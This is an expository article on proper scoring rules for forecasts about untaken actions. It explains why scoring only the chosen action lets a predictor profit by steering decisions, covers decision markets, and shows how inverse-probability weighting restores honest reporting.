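# Honest Predictions About Untaken Actions: Proper Scoring Rules for Learning Agents

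## Scoring rules and predictions about possible actions

People choosing between actions often ask someone else what each action would lead to. The one who asks and then chooses is the *principal*, a term from economics, and the one who answers is the *predictor*, which may be a human expert, a computer program or a trained model. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between investments in solar and wind energy. If the company asks for the chance of a profit from each and then invests in one, it eventually sees whether that investment made money, but it never finds out what the other would have earned.

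The company wants to pay for this advice in a way that gives the predictor no reason to lie. For ordinary forecasts, where everyone can wait and see what happens, statisticians have for decades used *proper scoring rules*, payment formulas under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting what it believes. The idea comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed such a rule for weather forecasts in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's 2025 review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the forecasting platforms Good Judgment Open and Metaculus now score their users with Brier's rule and a logarithmic one. It is much less obvious that such formulas still work when part of the forecast concerns an investment nobody makes.

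### Scoring a single event

The *outcome* $y$ of an event, such as the solar investment making a profit, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The predictor's *belief* $p$ is the probability it assigns to $y=1$, and its *report* $f$ is the probability it states. The two can differ, and the report is *honest* when they are equal.

A scoring rule $S(f,y)$ fixes what the predictor receives for each combination of report and outcome. The predictor does not know $y$ when it reports, so it has to go by the *expected score*, the average of the two possible scores weighted by its own belief:

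$$\bar S(f,p) = p\,S(f,1) + (1-p)\,S(f,0).$$

The rule is *proper* if, whatever the belief $p$, no report has a higher expected score than $f=p$. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that is only proper may give the expert no reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues note that always paying the expert five dollars is proper, and under that rule a dishonest expert earns as much as an honest one.

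Two strictly proper rules turn up again and again. The *Brier score* is minus the squared distance between report and outcome,

$$S(f,y) = -(f-y)^2,$$

so it runs from $-1$ (certain and wrong) to $0$ (certain and right). The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever happened, $\ln f$ if $y=1$ and $\ln(1-f)$ if $y=0$. It has no floor. A predictor that rules an event out and then sees it happen scores minus infinity, which is why some authors, Chen and colleagues among them, leave the log score out of their formal results.

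Suppose the predictor believes that solar has a 0.7 chance of a profit. If it reports 0.7, it expects a Brier score of

$$0.7\times(-0.3^2) + 0.3\times(-0.7^2) = -0.063 - 0.147 = -0.21.$$

If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, it does better whenever solar succeeds (it loses 0.01 instead of 0.09) but much worse when solar fails (0.81 instead of 0.49), and the expected score drops to

$$0.7\times(-0.1^2) + 0.3\times(-0.9^2) = -0.007 - 0.243 = -0.25.$$

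The log score ranks the two reports the same way, at about $-0.61$ for the honest one and $-0.76$ for the exaggeration.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the company paid in proportion to the probability placed on what happened, so $f$ after a profit and $1-f$ after a loss. With a belief of 0.7, the predictor expects $0.7f + 0.3(1-f) = 0.3 + 0.4f$. This is highest at $f=1$, so the predictor should claim to be certain of a profit. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find the same fault in the version of this "linear score" for continuous quantities, despite its intuitive appeal.

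### The part of the score that no report can change

In the example the exaggeration cost $0.25-0.21=0.04$, which is $(0.7-0.9)^2$. This is no accident. Writing out the expected squared error and collecting terms gives

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = f^2 - 2pf + p = (p-f)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term, $(p-f)^2$, penalizes the gap between belief and report, and is zero when the predictor is honest. The second term, $p(1-p)$, does not depend on $f$. It is the loss that even an honest predictor expects because the event is uncertain.

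The unavoidable part is smaller for more predictable events. At a belief of 0.5 it is 0.25, the largest value it can take. At 0.7 it is 0.21, at 0.9 it is 0.09, and at 0.99 it is below 0.01. It is the same for an investment with a 10% chance of profit as for one with a 90% chance. The predictor's best attainable score therefore depends on how predictable the investment is, and hardly at all on whether it is worth making. An honest predictor can expect a good score even on an investment that is almost certain to fail.

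All proper scoring rules split in this way, as long as the quantities involved are finite. Statisticians call the unavoidable part the *entropy* of the rule and the misreporting penalty its *divergence*. For the log score, these are Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory.

When the event is fixed in advance, the unavoidable part is a constant, so a predictor maximising its score can ignore it and still has reason to be honest. But it makes scores for different events hard to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that weather is much more predictable in some places and seasons than in others, so a better score may reflect an easier job. Meteorologists have tried to correct for this with *skill scores*, which rescale a forecaster's average score so that a reference forecast (usually the historical record for the location and date) gets 0 and a perfect forecast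 gets 1. However, skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier version, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from reporting forecasts that differ from one's true beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but does not vanish for any finite number.

### Which rules are proper

The Brier and log scores are two members of an infinite family, and there is a complete description of it. Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, that is, a curve that never bends downwards, and every convex function on the probabilities yields a proper scoring rule. (This sets aside some conditions on infinite values.) For an event with two outcomes the recipe is

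$$S(f,y) = G(f) + G'(f)\,(y-f),$$

where $G$ is the convex function and $G'(f)$ its slope at the report. Where the curve has a kink, any slope that keeps the line below the curve will do. The rule is strictly proper exactly when $G$ is strictly convex, meaning that it has no straight stretches.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends picturing this as the curve $G$ over the interval from 0 to 1, with a tangent line at the reported probability. The line's height at 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it does not. If the predictor's belief is $p$, its expected score is a weighted average of those two heights, which equals the line's height at $p$ because the line is straight. A convex curve lies on or above all of its tangents, so no report can give an expected score higher than $G(p)$, and reporting $p$ gives exactly $G(p)$.

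For the Brier score, the curve is $G(f)=-f(1-f)$, the negative of the unavoidable part. The tangent at 0.9 touches the curve at a height of $-0.09$ and has slope 0.8, so its height at 0.7 is $-0.09-0.8\times0.2=-0.25$. The curve's height there is $-0.21$, so the gap is 0.04, as before.

The converse also holds. Take any proper rule and let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest predictor with belief $p$. For each possible report, the expected score is a straight line as a function of the belief, and propriety means that $G(p)$ is the highest of these lines at $p$. The maximum of a collection of straight lines is always convex, so $G$ is convex.

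John McCarthy published the first version of this result in 1956. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) recounts that he asserted that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve" and omitted the proofs. Leonard Savage developed the theory in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous and much more general version, which also covers forecasts of continuous quantities. Conventions differ between papers. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, so lower is better and the function is concave. Gneiting and Raftery sum the Brier score over both outcomes, so their numbers are twice those above.

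Sometimes the principal wants an average rather than a probability. The company, for example, may only want to know how much money solar will make on average. Squared error works for this too. If $y$ is now the profit and the predictor's belief about it has mean $\mu$, the expected squared error of a report $f$ is $(f-\mu)^2$ plus the variance of $y$, so the best report is the mean. (The Brier score is the special case in which $y$ is 0 or 1 and the mean is a probability.) Squared error cannot elicit anything beyond the mean. A predictor that is sure of a profit of two million and one that expects either nothing or four million, with equal chances, both do best to report two million. Squared error is therefore proper for the whole distribution of profits but not strictly proper.

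### Honesty and accuracy

A proper scoring rule gives a predictor reason to report its belief, even if that belief is wrong. Suppose the predictor believes an investment has a 0.7 probability of paying off, but investments like it pay off 40% of the time. Reporting 0.7 is honest, and over many such cases it gets an average Brier score of $-(0.3^2+0.24)=-0.33$. Reporting 0.4 would be dishonest but, by luck, accurate, and would average $-0.24$. The predictor has no reason to switch, because by its own belief it expects $-0.30$ from reporting 0.4 and $-0.21$ from reporting 0.7.

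Scores can also be used to compare the accuracy of predictors. Over enough forecasts of the same events, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will score better than all others under any strictly proper rule. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that when all the forecasters are somewhat wrong, different proper rules can rank them differently even with unlimited data, because the rules weigh errors differently.

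### One forecast for each action

A *conditional forecast* gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each available action. In Chen and colleagues' example, the expert forecasts a 2/3 chance of profit if the company chooses solar and a 2/5 chance if it chooses wind.

The principal then uses a *decision rule*, a function that turns the forecast into a choice. Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011) allows the rule to produce either a single action or a set of probabilities from which the principal draws one. The most natural rule is the *max rule*, which always takes the action with the best reported forecast, here solar. If there are more possible outcomes than profit and loss, the principal can assign a value to each and take the action with the highest average value under the forecast. A random rule might instead choose each action with probability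 proportional to its reported chance of success, which here means solar with probability 5/8 and wind with probability 3/8.

After the principal acts, the obvious way to reward the predictor is to apply an ordinary scoring rule to the forecast for the action taken and ignore the forecasts for the other actions. The predictor's incentives when forecasting those other actions then depend as much on the decision rule as on the scoring rule.

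Defining a correct forecast also becomes harder. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) distinguish two kinds of correctness in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A conditional forecast is *observationally correct* if it gives the true probabilities for every action that has some chance of being taken, and *counterfactually correct* if it does so for every action that has no chance of being taken. They assume the predictor knows the true probabilities, so in their setting a correct report is the same as an honest one.

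Suppose the true chances of profit are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the company uses the max rule. Four possible reports compare as follows.

| Reported for solar | Reported for wind | Action taken | Observationally correct | Counterfactually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/5 | Solar | Yes | Yes |
| 2/3 | 1/10 | Solar | Yes | No |
| 3/10 | 2/5 | Wind | Yes | No |
| 9/10 | 2/5 | Solar | No | Yes |

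The second report is wrong about wind, but the company still invests in solar, so the error does no harm. The third report is wrong about solar and leads the company to choose wind, the worse investment. The company could not detect either error from its own records. If it followed the third report a thousand times, wind would be profitable about 40% of the time, as the predictor said. A predictor can therefore give bad advice even when all of its predictions that can be checked are accurate.

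The third report also shows that which part of a forecast the principal can check depends on the forecast itself, because the forecast determines the action. A rule with *full support* gives every action a probability above zero whatever the report, so under such a rule an observationally correct forecast is correct about every action. However, the company must then sometimes invest in what looks like the worse option.

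### The same problem in machine learning

Machine learning researchers know this situation under other names. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards rather than from examples labeled with the right answers. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action, or a probability for each action, in a given situation. The simplest case is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The learner faces several machines with unknown payouts, pulls one arm at a time, and sees only what that arm pays. A learner that always pulls the arm with the best record so far may never discover that another is better, so it has to do some *exploration*, which means trying an action to learn from it rather than for the expected reward.

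The company choosing between solar and wind faces a bandit problem with an adviser, and its decision rule is a policy that takes the adviser's report as input. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulate several learning agents that hold different pieces of information about a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees some information about the situation before each choice. The agents report probabilities and learn from feedback given by a strictly proper scoring rule adapted to decisions.

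### What the predictor can influence

In his 1956 paper, McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. This suits weather forecasting but fails for the company, whose choice determines whether there is any solar investment to make a profit. The usual replacement is the weaker assumption that the report may influence which action the principal takes but, once the action is fixed, does not affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call this condition *forecast invariance*. It rules out, for instance, a published forecast of failure that frightens away the solar plant's customers, and for now it is a working assumption.

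The standard model has three further assumptions. First, the predictor knows the decision rule. Second, it is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it cares about its average score and not about the spread. Third, it has no stake in the decision itself. Chen and Kash stipulate that the expert cares which action the principal takes only insofar as it affects her expected score, so the model doesn't cover an expert who owns shares in the wind company.

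That exception is large. To get a high score, a predictor has to account for which action will be taken as well as how accurately it reports on that action, because the unavoidable loss $p(1-p)$ is rarely the same for both actions.

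## How scoring only the chosen action rewards misreporting

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave the first formal treatment of this problem in their 2010 paper, *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. They showed that a predictor can raise its expected score by persuading the principal not to take the better action. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the paper. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25, and the predictor knows both probabilities. The principal uses the max rule to choose an action and the Brier score to score the predictor's forecast for that action.

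If the predictor is honest, the principal takes A and the predictor expects a score of $-0.25$. Suppose it reports 0.2 for A instead and stays honest about B. The principal now takes B, and the predictor expects

$$0.25\times(-0.75^2) + 0.75\times(-0.25^2) = -0.141 - 0.047 \approx -0.19.$$

The table compares these two reports with two lies that backfire.

| Reported for A | Reported for B | Action taken | Expected Brier score |
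|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | B | −0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | A | −0.41 |

Exaggerating B to 0.6 also makes the principal take B, but the principal then compares the exaggerated number with the outcome, and the penalty is larger than the gain. Exaggerating A doesn't change the decision and only lowers the score. The predictor benefits from lying about the action the principal won't take. It can report any number below 0.25 for A, because the principal will then take B and nobody will compare the report for A with an outcome. The predictor gains 0.06 points, and the principal's chance of success drops by half.

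The standard assumption that the predictor has no stake in the decision rules out only outside interests, but here the stake comes from the score itself, which is higher on average after one decision than after the other. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) places this in a wider family of cases where something that depends on the report undermines a proper score's incentive for honesty. Another is a forecasting competition in which only the winner gets a prize, which gives entrants a reason to make their forecasts more extreme than their beliefs.

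### When the lie pays

An honest predictor's expected loss under the Brier score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success probability of the action taken. If A is the better action, the gain from steering the principal to B is therefore

$$p_A(1-p_A) - p_B(1-p_B) = (p_A-p_B)(1-p_A-p_B).$$

The first factor is positive because A is better, so lying raises the predictor's expected score exactly when the two probabilities add up to less than 1. In the example they add up to 0.75. For the company choosing between solar at 2/3 and wind at 2/5, they add up to slightly more than 1, so solar, the better investment, is also the more predictable one. A predictor that led the company to choose wind would lower its own expected score.

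When every action is more likely to fail than to succeed, the predictor always expects its highest score if the principal takes the worst one, and that score rises as the action gets worse. If B had a 1% chance of success instead of 25%, the predictor could expect an almost perfect score, about $-0.01$, by persuading the principal to take it.

The log score has the same fault. In the example, honest reporting scores about $-0.69$ and steering to B scores about $-0.56$. Boeken and colleagues describe a similar incentive for a traffic forecaster. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, the forecaster can score better by announcing a terrible one there, so that drivers switch to Route B, where traffic is easier to forecast. The forecast for Route B turns out to be accurate, and nobody learns whether Route A would have been jammed.

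### No payment makes honesty strictly best

The Brier and log scores use only the forecast for the action taken. Othman and Sandholm proved that no payment is strictly proper if the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that each report leads to one action. This is true even if the payment depends on everything the principal sees: the whole report, the action and the outcome.

To see why, suppose two predictors both believe that A has a 0.5 chance of success, but the first believes that B has a 0.25 chance and the second that B has a 0.1 chance. Under the max rule, the principal takes A whichever belief is reported. Let $V_1$ be the expected payment for reporting $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $V_2$ the expected payment for reporting $(0.5, 0.1)$. Both payments depend only on how A turns out, and the predictors agree about A, so they agree on $V_1$ and $V_2$. If the payment is strictly proper, each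 predictor must expect strictly more from its honest report than from the other report. This requires $V_1 > V_2$ for the first predictor and $V_2 > V_1$ for the second, which is a contradiction.

The argument works whenever two different reports lead to the same action and contain the same forecast for it. Every deterministic rule has such a pair. For example, if there are two actions and each forecast can be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, there are nine possible reports but only six combinations of a chosen action and its forecast, so at least two reports must share both.

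A decision rule that randomizes after some reports but not others does little better. Chen and colleagues show that with a single predictor, strict properness allows the rule to give an action zero probability only after a very sparse (*nowhere dense*) set of reports. The reason is again that a predictor has no incentive to be accurate about an action that the principal never tries.

### Asking only for honesty about the chosen action

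A principal that only wants to choose well might settle for less. If it learns the truth about the action it takes, and that action really is the best, it hardly matters what the predictor reported about the others. Othman and Sandholm introduced *quasi-strict properness* for this purpose. Chen and Kash define it, in a form that also covers random decision rules, by two conditions:

- No report has a higher expected score than the honest one.
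- Every report that is wrong about an action the principal might take after that report has a strictly lower expected score than the honest one.

A predictor may then lie about an action the principal won't take, as long as it gains nothing by it. In the example, the Brier score meets the second condition, accuracy about whichever action the principal takes, because the highest-scoring report is honest about B. It fails the first condition because an honest report scores $-0.25$, lower than the lie's $-0.19$.

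The wording of the second condition matters when two actions are tied. Suppose both actions have a 0.5 chance of success and the predictor reports 0.4 for the first. The principal takes the second action, which is just as good, and the predictor's expected score stays the same. Chen and Kash point out that this harmless lie violates Othman and Sandholm's original definition, even under the scoring rule that Othman and Sandholm designed to satisfy it. The newer definition permits the lie because the principal doesn't take the misreported action.

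No *symmetric* score is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule. A score is symmetric if $S(f,1)=S(1-f,0)$, so that forecasting 0.8 and seeing a success earns as much as forecasting 0.2 and seeing a failure. The Brier and log scores are symmetric. To prove the claim by contradiction, suppose some symmetric score is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule, and let $G(p)$ be the expected score of a predictor that honestly reports $p$ for the action taken.

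1. $G$ can never fall as $p$ rises. Let A succeed with probability $p$ and B with a smaller probability $q$. An honest predictor gets A chosen and expects $G(p)$. If it reports a number below $q$ for A and is honest about B, it gets B chosen and expects $G(q)$. Honesty has to do at least as well, so $G(p)\ge G(q)$.

2. Symmetry makes $G$ the same at $p$ and at $1-p$:

$$G(1-p) = (1-p)\,S(1-p,1) + p\,S(1-p,0) = (1-p)\,S(p,0) + p\,S(p,1) = G(p).$$

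3. Together, these make $G$ flat. It cannot rise anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, for instance, because it never falls and has the same value at both ends.

4. A flat $G$ leaves no strict reason to be honest about A. Let B's chance of success be so small that the principal takes A in any case, and fix some report $f$ for A. The expected score of this report is a straight line as a function of the predictor's belief $p$. To make honesty strictly best, the line would have to reach the flat level at $p=f$ and lie below it for beliefs on either side. A straight line can't do that.

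The principal needs a scoring rule that gives an honest predictor a higher score when the chosen action is more likely to succeed, but a symmetric rule gives the same score for a certain failure as for a certain success. According to Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Othman and Sandholm found that the existing asymmetric rules did not meet this requirement either. They also constructed a new one that does, by giving a higher score after a success than after a failure.

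Adding the forecasts for the other actions to the scoring formula doesn't help. Boeken and colleagues, generalizing another result of Othman and Sandholm, show that when the principal takes the action with the best forecast, those forecasts can affect a proper score only by changing which action is chosen.

Whether the predictor reports honestly also depends on the decision rule. In Othman and Sandholm's model, where the payment doesn't depend on which action the principal took, a deterministic rule can have a quasi-strictly proper score only if it switches between actions when their forecasts are equal. Suppose a company keeps its current supplier unless a rival's chance of delivering on time is at least ten percentage points higher. If the true chances are 0.5 for the current supplier and 0.55 for the rival, honest reports lead the company to keep its current supplier. If the predictor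 expects a higher payment when the chosen supplier is more likely to deliver on time, it reports 0.4 for the current supplier to make the company switch. Chen and Kash go beyond the max rule by allowing payments that also depend on the action.

### Decision markets

A principal may have many advisers instead of one. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed the *decision market*, a set of prediction markets with one for each action. Their final prices guide the principal's choice. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, traders take turns changing the current forecast in public. Each trader earns the score of its own forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced. Hanson suggested that the principal void the markets for the actions it doesn't take, so nobody wins or loses anything in them.

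This subtraction removes the temptation in the A/B example. The old and new forecasts both suffer the unavoidable loss $p(1-p)$, so it cancels. If a trader with belief $p$ changes a price from $f_{\text{old}}$ to $f_{\text{new}}$, its expected gain under the Brier score is

$$(p-f_{\text{old}})^2 - (p-f_{\text{new}})^2,$$

provided that the principal takes the action in question. A trader has nothing to gain from a predictable action as such. It gains the most from an action whose price was badly wrong, and so it wants the principal to take that one.

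Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the solar and wind company. The current prices are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance of making a profit. If the trader only corrects the solar price, the company invests in wind, voids the solar market and pays the trader nothing, because the trader didn't improve the wind price. So the trader corrects solar to 1/3 and also claims that wind has no chance. The company then invests in solar, which the trader believes is the worse investment, and the trader expects to gain 2/9 for correcting the solar price. (The quadratic score in this example sums over both outcomes, which doubles the squared correction of 1/9.) The trader loses nothing by lying about wind, since the company voids that market.

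In another example, from Chen, Kash and colleagues' *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, a manager is choosing between two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. Correcting only A's price earns the expert nothing, because the manager still hires B. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert collects the reward for correcting A's price. A single predictor paid by the Brier score would have had no reason to lie here, because 80% is further from 50% than 70% is, which makes B the more predictable choice as well as the better one.

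A trader can also profit by exaggerating the worse action, even though the principal will then check the exaggeration. Suppose A trades at 0.2 and the last trader believes that 0.45 is right, while B trades at 0.5 and the trader agrees. Correcting A to 0.45 earns nothing because B is still ahead. Raising A to 0.51 makes the principal take A, for an expected gain of

$$(0.45-0.2)^2 - (0.45-0.51)^2 = 0.0625 - 0.0036 \approx 0.059.$$

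The closer the trader believes A is to B, the less it needs to exaggerate and the less it loses by doing so, but it still earns the reward for correcting the old price. Othman and Sandholm showed that because of such cases, no scoring rule gives traders the right incentives in a decision market with the max rule. The asymmetric score that works for a single predictor also fails here, because its extra reward for likely successes cancels in the subtraction.

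*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* extends the impossibility from deterministic rules to all rules without full support, meaning rules that give some action zero probability after some final forecast. No payment is strictly proper for a decision market that uses such a rule. These results concern *myopic* traders, who care only about their earnings from the current forecast. A trader who forecasts more than once can have further reasons to mislead, even in an ordinary prediction market, because they can push others towards a wrong price and later profit by correcting it.

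Teschner and colleagues tested whether real people do this. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them trade for eight rounds. Each round had two urns of 100 balls, with either 32 or 68 black balls in each urn, and one market per urn. The participants knew how many black balls each urn held, but the principal didn't. The principal wanted to draw a black ball, and in the main condition it drew from the urn with the higher final price. For other participants, the principal chose an urn at random, was only more likely to choose the urn with the higher price, or drew from both urns.

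Participants manipulated prices only if they were trading alone and could move the prices far enough, and if the decision followed the prices exactly or very closely. The manipulation disappeared in a second experiment, where each participant had one fellow trader. A principal that chose partly at random made more wrong decisions than one that always followed the prices. Teschner and colleagues conclude that manipulation may not be much of a problem in practice, and that when it isn't, always following the prices is the better choice.

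A cautious principal might be wary of the second half of that conclusion, because the average participant earned about $2.50 in a session of around 15 minutes, which is little reason to search for a clever lie. The disappearance of manipulation is also consistent with the theory, since the profitable lies above depend on having the last move, and a trader can't be sure of that when there is a second trader. The experiment is better evidence about casual traders than about someone with a large sum at stake or a program that searches systematically for the report with the highest score.

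### Random choice is not enough

So far, the problem has come from forecasts that the principal never checks. Boeken and colleagues prove that occasionally trying every action, so that a lie about any of them might be detected, isn't enough to prevent misreporting if the score is *unweighted*. An unweighted score applies an ordinary scoring rule to the forecast for the action taken, regardless of how likely the principal was to take that action.

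Their theorem assumes forecast invariance, so the report affects the outcome only through the choice of action. The principal's way of reacting to reports can be any deterministic rule or any rule with full support. The last assumption is about the score. There must be a hard-to-predict event with probability $p_0$, an easier one with probability $p_1$, and a wrong forecast $\tilde f$ for the easier one such that

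$$\bar S(p_0,p_0) < \bar S(\tilde f,p_1) < \bar S(p_1,p_1).$$

Under this condition, a somewhat wrong forecast of the easy event still has a higher expected score than an honest forecast of the hard one. For example, with the Brier score, an honest forecast of an event with probability $p_0=0.5$ has an expected score of $-0.25$. For an event with probability $p_1=0.25$, a wrong forecast of $\tilde f=0.4$ has an expected score of $-0.21$, and an honest forecast has about $-0.19$. The usual strictly proper scores all meet the condition, because some events are easier to predict than others and a slightly wrong forecast lowers the expected score only a little. By the theorem, there is some way of reacting to reports for which the predictor does better with a forecast that is wrong about an action the principal might take.

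The proof constructs a principal that avoids the predictable action whenever the forecast for it is right. In Boeken and colleagues' example, A and B have their usual chances of 0.5 and 0.25, and the principal takes B only if the predictor reports at most 0.4 for A and at least 0.4 for B. An honest report leads to A and an expected score of $-0.25$. Reporting 0.4 for both leads to B and an expected score of $-0.21$, even though both forecasts are wrong. If the principal instead follows this rule two thirds of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin between the actions, each action has at least a 1/6 chance of being taken. The false report still scores higher, at about $-0.22$ compared with $-0.24$ for the honest one.

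An unweighted score can reward misreporting even when the principal uses an ordinary mixture of the max rule and chance. This matters because the theorem only shows that such a score fails for some principals in a very broad class, and a principal that sets its own decision rule can avoid the strangest rules. In the A/B example, suppose the principal takes the action with the better forecast with probability 5/6 and the other with probability 1/6. Honest reports again have an expected score of about $-0.24$. If the predictor instead reports roughly 0.29 for both actions, with B very slightly ahead, its expected score is about $-0.21$. Because the principal now sometimes takes A, a large misreport about A would lower the expected score more than shifting both forecasts until they nearly meet. The predictor therefore misreports both actions, whereas under the pure max rule its forecast for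 the action taken was honest.

More randomness does help eventually. If the principal takes the worse-looking action with probability $x$, the best lie in this example puts both forecasts at about $0.25+0.25x$, and its advantage over honesty is

$$0.0625\,(1-3x+x^2).$$

This stays positive until $x$ reaches about 0.38, so the principal would have to take the action that looks worse at least 38% of the time for an honest report to be the best one. If the two chances of success were 0.2 and 0.1, the same calculation would give about 48%, which is almost the same as ignoring the advice and choosing at random.

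### What a way out has to change

The decision rules that are best for the principal tend to be the ones that encourage misreporting, so letting the principal choose a different rule doesn't solve the problem. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) finds that when a principal chooses its own rule for acting on scored reports, the scoring is no longer proper under the rule that maximizes the principal's welfare. A rule that ignored the reports would stop the predictor from influencing the action, but the principal would then have no reason to ask for reports.

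Given the results above, the principal has three ways to address misreporting. It can give every action some chance of being chosen, but it must then weight the scores to correct for the unequal chances. It can pay the predictor more when the chosen action turns out well, so that the predictor no longer prefers a predictable failure. Or it can score several predictors against each other on the same outcome, so that none gains by steering the principal towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict.

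## Choosing at random and weighting the score

A principal can give the predictor a reason to be honest about every action by choosing partly at random and dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. Chen and colleagues proposed this for decision markets in 2011, and it also works with a single predictor. Boeken and colleagues call it *inverse-probability weighting*, a term from statistics. The procedure has four steps.

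1. The predictor reports a forecast $f_a$ for each action $a$.
2. The decision rule turns the report into a probability $\pi_a$ for each action, always above zero.
3. The principal draws an action with these probabilities, takes it and sees the outcome $y$.
4. The principal pays $S(f_a,y)/\pi_a$, where $S$ is a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

The probabilities can depend on the forecasts, so the principal may choose the best-looking action with any probability below 1.

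### Why the probabilities cancel

Let $p_a$ be the predictor's belief about action $a$. The principal takes this action with probability $\pi_a$, and if it does, the predictor expects $\bar S(f_a,p_a)/\pi_a$. Its expected payment over all the actions is

$$\sum_a \pi_a\,\frac{\bar S(f_a,p_a)}{\pi_a} = \sum_a \bar S(f_a,p_a).$$

The predictor would expect this same payment if the principal could take every action and score every forecast. The report still influences which action the principal takes, but that no longer affects the expected payment. Each term in the sum contains the forecast for only one action, and since $S$ is strictly proper, only the honest forecast maximizes that term.

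With the Brier score, the sum equals

$$-\sum_a (p_a-f_a)^2 - \sum_a p_a(1-p_a).$$

The second part is the unavoidable loss. Without the weights, the predictor could reduce this loss by steering the principal towards a predictable action. With the weights, it includes the loss for every action, whichever one the principal takes, so it is constant again and the predictor can ignore it.

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant usually picks the same few questions, students will study for those and neglect the rest. But if the assistant might pick any question, and scales up the marks for the ones they rarely pick, a student's expected grade is the same as if the whole exam were graded. Each question is therefore worth as much effort as it would be under full grading.

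### The A/B example with weights

In the earlier example, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, and the predictor can make B look better by reporting 0.2 for A. Suppose the principal takes the action with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time.

| Reported for A | Reported for B | Action taken 99% of the time | Expected score, unweighted | Expected score, weighted |
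|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.249 | −0.4375 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.189 | −0.5275 |

Without weights, the lie scores almost as well as it does under the max rule. With weights, the honest predictor expects $-0.25$ for A and $-0.1875$ for B, a total of $-0.4375$. The lie lowers the expected score for A to $-0.34$ and doesn't change the expected score for B. It therefore lowers the total by 0.09, or $(0.5-0.2)^2$, which is the ordinary Brier penalty for reporting 0.2 with a belief of 0.5.

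A 1% chance of checking the forecast for A is enough because each check carries such a large penalty. After the lie, the principal takes A one time in a hundred. When it does, it multiplies the score by 100, so the predictor loses 64 points if A succeeds and 4 if A fails.

The honest predictor faces similar losses even though it does nothing wrong. When the principal draws B, the predictor loses 6.25 points if B fails and 56.25 if B succeeds.

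### Why every action needs a chance

The weighted score works for any decision rule with full support. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen and colleagues show that no score works for any other rule, so they conclude that a decision market can make honesty strictly best for every trader if and only if its rule has full support.

The impossibility proof is much the same as for the max rule. Two traders who disagree only about an action the principal won't take expect the same payment from any given report, so honest reporting can't be strictly best for both.

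The argument holds the final forecast fixed while comparing reports, which makes sense in a market because other traders may determine the final prices. A single predictor's own report determines the action probabilities, and this leaves room for a few exceptions. Chen and Kash give one that also avoids the huge payments. The principal takes each action with probability proportional to its reported chance of success, and pays

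$$-\sum_b f_b^2 + 2y\sum_b f_b,$$

where the sums run over all the actions. To find the expected payment, note that the overall chance of success is $\sum_b f_b p_b$ divided by $\sum_b f_b$. The denominator cancels, which leaves

$$-\sum_b f_b^2 + 2\sum_b f_b p_b = \sum_b p_b^2 - \sum_b (p_b-f_b)^2.$$

Honesty is again strictly best. With two actions, the payment always lies between $-2$ and 2. The rule lacks full support because the principal never takes an action whose reported chance is zero. However, falsely reporting zero for an action $b$ still lowers the expected payment by $p_b^2$.

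This rule serves the principal poorly, however. In the A/B example, it selects the worse action a third of the time. It also fails in a market. Suppose the prices are 0.8 and 0.7 and the next trader agrees with both. The trader should leave them unchanged, but Chen and Kash calculate that its best report is 0.75 for both actions.

This happens because the trader has to subtract the old forecast's score, which under this formula is higher after a success than after a failure. By making the prices equal, the trader moves some probability to the worse action and so lowers the score it has to subtract. Its expected gain is 0.005. A later trader with the same beliefs would leave the prices at 0.75, so the principal could not tell from them which action is better.

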